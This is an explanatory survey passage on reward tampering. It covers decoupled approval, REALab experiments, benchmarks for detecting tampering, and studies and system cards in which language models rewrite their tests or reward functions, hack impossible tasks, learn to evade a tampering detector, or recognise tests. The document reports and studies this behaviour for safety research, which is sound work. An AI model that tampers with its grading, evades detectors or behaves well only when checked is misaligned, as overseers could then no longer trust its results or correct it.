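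The guarantee also requires the function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could see the function and would cooperate more with an agent whose function was friendlier, the agent would have a reason to edit it.

Many reward functions come from human feedback, which an agent might manipulate as well. Designers can instead treat the feedback as evidence about an unknown intended reward. Falsifying the feedback wouldn't change that reward, so the agent gains only by making the feedback more informative.

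Somebody has to specify how the feedback depends on the intended reward. The agent can't learn this from data, because it never observes the intended reward. If the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction. The agent can also go too far in seeking information, for example by forcefully interrogating the user about their preferences.

Alternatively, the agent can optimise the reward function that people would have settled on if it had followed some fixed, safe policy. The agent then has to predict what they would have done, and it may ignore a real correction that they wouldn't have made under that policy. Both approaches can require a lot of computation.

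The table shows what the best policy for each kind of agent does on the grid. Three of the designs lead to the intended result.

| What the agent optimises | What it does |
|---|---|
| Observed reward | Makes rocks and diamonds both pay, then collects both |
| Current function, allowing for later changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current function, ignoring later changes | Doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
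| Intended reward, learned from feedback | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Function that a safe policy would have led to | Predicts the user's correction and collects diamonds |

An agent can also feed the reward function false data without changing the function itself, as when the cart's agent knocks its rangefinder out of line. If the agent steers by the same rangefinder, it has some reason not to do this, because it would lose its own view of the track. Giving the reward function a separate sensor would remove that reason.

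Computing the reward from the agent's belief about the state can remove its motive to tamper. Designers can also base the reward on the full record of actions and sensor readings. If a fixed policy can do the task reliably, some function of this record rewards an agent only if it has followed that policy so far. But designers who could write that function could usually program the policy directly.

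All these results concern what an agent would gain by tampering, given what it optimises, but it can be hard to tell what a learning algorithm optimises. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) describes two versions of an algorithm that receive the same feedback. One version omits a correction for how often the agent asks about each action, and in one example that omission alone makes it converge to tampering.

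### Asking about one action while taking another

The same paper proposes a method that works with ordinary neural-network training. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, and a supervisor rates how good the other would be. The agent trains only on that rating. This is a form of decoupled feedback, but the feedback is about other actions in the agent's current situation rather than about other states.

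Suppose the cart's agent can either drive towards the goal, which the supervisor would score 1, or ram the end of the track, which the supervisor would score 0. Ramming also disturbs the feedback, so the next reported score is 5 too high, whichever action it evaluates. An ordinary agent that rams the end of the track sees a score of 5, so it learns to ram.

Suppose the agent rams half the time under decoupled approval. The disturbance then adds an average of 2.5 to every answer. Driving appears to be worth 3.5 and ramming 2.5, so driving still looks better by 1.

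The general proof is short. Let π(k) be the probability that the agent asks about action k, δ(k) the supervisor's true score for that action, and c the disturbance. The training step moves the policy in the direction that makes k more likely, ∇log π(k), in proportion to the reported score. Because c depends on the action taken and not on the question, the average step is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)].

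The last factor is zero because probabilities add up to 1, so raising some lowers others by the same total amount. The average step is therefore the same as it would be without any disturbance.

The proof assumes that the disturbance adds the same amount to every answer, which the paper acknowledges is too strong an assumption for many real settings. For instance, an agent might persuade its supervisor that ramming is a good idea, which would raise only the score for ramming. If ramming adds 5 only to answers about ramming, and the agent rams with probability p, ramming appears to be worth 5p on average. Training still favours driving as long as p is below one in five. The paper suggests that a guarantee of this kind may be possible when such actions are rare enough.

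### Testing it in REALab

*REALab* stores the agent's feedback in physical objects. The distance between two blocks in a three-dimensional room represents the latest score, so an agent can change the score it receives by pushing a block. In the main experiment, the agent could collect small apples worth 1 each, then stand on a sensor to unlock a door and collect an apple worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the reported score differed from the true one by more than 10 at any point.

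| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a penalty from a detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with a secure reward gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate measures accidental tampering. The agent trained using decoupled approval with policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, tampered no more often than that.

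Most of the improvement came before decoupling. All the approval agents consider only the next score, because the supervisor's approval is supposed to account for later consequences. They therefore had no reason to look for the blocks, and those without decoupling tampered only when they came across the blocks on the way to the apples. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

The detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on an ordinary agent it hadn't seen before. The researchers then trained an agent against the detector, subtracting a penalty for suspected tampering from the reward and ending any episode in which the detector was more than 50% confident of tampering. The agent eventually learned to get past the detector, tampering in 46% of episodes without triggering an early end. This is direct evidence that a detector that works well on an ordinary agent can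 perform poorly on one trained against it.

If designers train the agent against a tampering detector, a fall in detected tampering may mean only that the agent has learned to evade the detector. They could instead keep the detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to deploy the finished agent.

The results probably overstate how well decoupled approval works, because a neural network trained on the true rewards acted as the supervisor. A human supervisor would have to judge the long-term effects of actions that the agent never took. The agents also needed about 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. Each result averages only two training runs, and the ordinary agents varied more, so the difference between 78% and 84% means little.

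### Learning to recognise tampering

Designers can also try to build better detectors instead of removing the motive to tamper. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides four sets of examples for this purpose. In one, short computer programs act on a simulated vault that contains a diamond. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and its printed list of contents. Some programs remove the diamond and falsify all three measurements, so a vote among them cannot reveal that the diamond is gone.

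A detector in this setting therefore also uses the text of the program. It starts as a language model that predicts the measurements, and the researchers then retrain it to judge whether the diamond is really there. The training data has 5,000 simple programs without tampering and 20,000 harder ones that may contain it. All three measurements are positive in half of the harder programs, and the diamond is gone in a fifth of that half, but the training labels don't show which ones.

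Another set consists of stories, written by the language model GPT-4, about an AI system that has to reach a profit target. An auditor checks the bank's website, calls the bank and examines the transactions. In some stories, the AI system deceives the auditor instead of making the money.

Roger and colleagues trained one detector to distinguish examples with conflicting measurements from simple ones, then applied it to cases where all the measurements agreed. This was the best method on most of the four datasets but did worse than the simplest alternatives on one. On most datasets, it also fell well short of a detector trained on the correct answers.

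These examples were fixed in advance, so no agent could adapt to the detectors. *REALab* gives reason to doubt that the detectors would be as accurate against an agent trained to avoid detection.

### Language models that can edit their tests

Language models can tamper by altering the programs that grade them. A model that satisfies a badly chosen test without interfering with it is gaming the test rather than tampering. Many experiments on "reward hacking" cover both.

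In an early experiment, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether gaming could lead to tampering. They trained models in a series of environments that were progressively easier to exploit, according to the summary in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026). Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function in a new environment, without having been trained to do so. This happened in less than 1% of cases, but further training against gaming and harmful behaviour didn't eliminate it.

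Tampering can become the usual behaviour when training rewards it directly. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, with about 3 and 4 billion parameters, on medium- and high-difficulty programming problems. A program earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed all the tests. The models could also rewrite the tests, although nobody prompted them to.

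For about ten training steps, both models often rewrote the tests but still failed, because their solutions couldn't pass the new tests either. They then tried to solve the problems legitimately, with little success. After about 25 steps they went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that any solution would pass, and this soon dominated their behaviour. Wu and Tang saw the same pattern in five training runs for each model.

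Wu and Tang's follow-up experiments suggest that the models returned to tampering because they earned too little reward from honest solutions. When given easier problems, one model kept solving them honestly, while the other, which solved fewer, still went back to rewriting tests. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could influence training, both models went back to tampering sooner. Designers can therefore reduce the incentive to tamper by setting tasks that an agent has a fair chance of completing, at least until it finds a way to tamper that earns more reward.

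Wu and Tang also found a pattern in the models' internal activity that distinguished tampering from other attempts. Reducing the reward of attempts that showed this pattern suppressed tampering more reliably than blocking the pattern while the models wrote their answers. Reducing the reward is another case of training against a detector, so longer training might produce tampering that doesn't show the pattern. Wu and Tang acknowledge that denying a model access to its tests is generally simpler than any such intervention.

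Tests that cover too little can have a similar effect even when the model can't edit them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a small language model that had to replace a series of digits according to rules. The grading program checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were correct. Over 20 rounds of training, the average reward rose while the share of fully correct answers fell.

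Auditing some of the answers and correcting the training accordingly raised the share of correct answers, even when the probability of an audit was only 25%. An audit acts as a trusted sensor that designers use only some of the time. It helps only if it checks what the ordinary grader misses and the model can't tamper with the audit.

### How capable are present agents of tampering?

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models on small grid worlds, comparing the observed reward with a hidden score for what the designers intended. The models saw the grid and the available actions but no description of the goal.

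In one world, an agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can also make dry tomatoes look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 in observed reward and only 3.4 on the hidden score. That gap is consistent with tampering, but the highest possible observed reward was about 55, so the model was far from tampering as effectively as the world allows. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both.

Other results fit the view that these models were poor attackers. In one world, all four took a forbidden shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present. On a racing circuit, GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping back and forth between two squares and collected less observed reward than a model that drove proper laps. Another test measured whether models allowed themselves to be switched off, and one model accidentally scored well because it mistook the switch for an object to collect.

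Confusion about the goal may explain part of the gap between the two scores. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. That was still below the 48 a related model reached without being told, so stating the goal clearly didn't fully solve the problem.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. The observed reward increased, but the hidden score didn't improve and sometimes fell. They attribute this to the models settling on behaviour that earned a high observed reward before discovering the safer alternative. Larger models within this range did the same, and encouraging exploration didn't help.

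Uuk and colleagues assessed the quality of 19 studies relevant to the loss of human control over AI. They rated the evidence for reward hacking as "weakly plausible", meaning it points towards the risk but has serious limitations. The rating isn't an estimate of probability. It rests on only two studies, including one by Denison and colleagues, and both used conditions that may not arise naturally. The assessment covers models released up to mid-2025. The newer experiments add to the evidence, but they also use artificial conditions and mostly small models.

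Developers' own tests offer some evidence about stronger models. *Reward Hacking*, a web page summarising Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates of reward hacking on tasks that are impossible to complete honestly.

| Model and task | Without a warning | With an instruction not to hack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, programming | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 45.0% | 37.5% |
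| Claude Mythos Preview, using a computer's graphical interface | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a computer's graphical interface | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The newer model hacked less often in every case, but it still hacked on one programming task in five even with the instruction. A model can't earn reward honestly on an impossible task, and that condition led Wu and Tang's models to tamper, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary work.

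Newer models don't always behave better. In tests of programming agents, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming", which is when a model reasons about how its work will be graded or rewarded. The card warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider signs that the model recognises tests. A model that can recognise tests is closer to the informed attacker of control theory than one that tampers by trial and error. If it behaved well only when it expected a check, a low rate of tampering in tests would reveal little about how often it tampers elsewhere.
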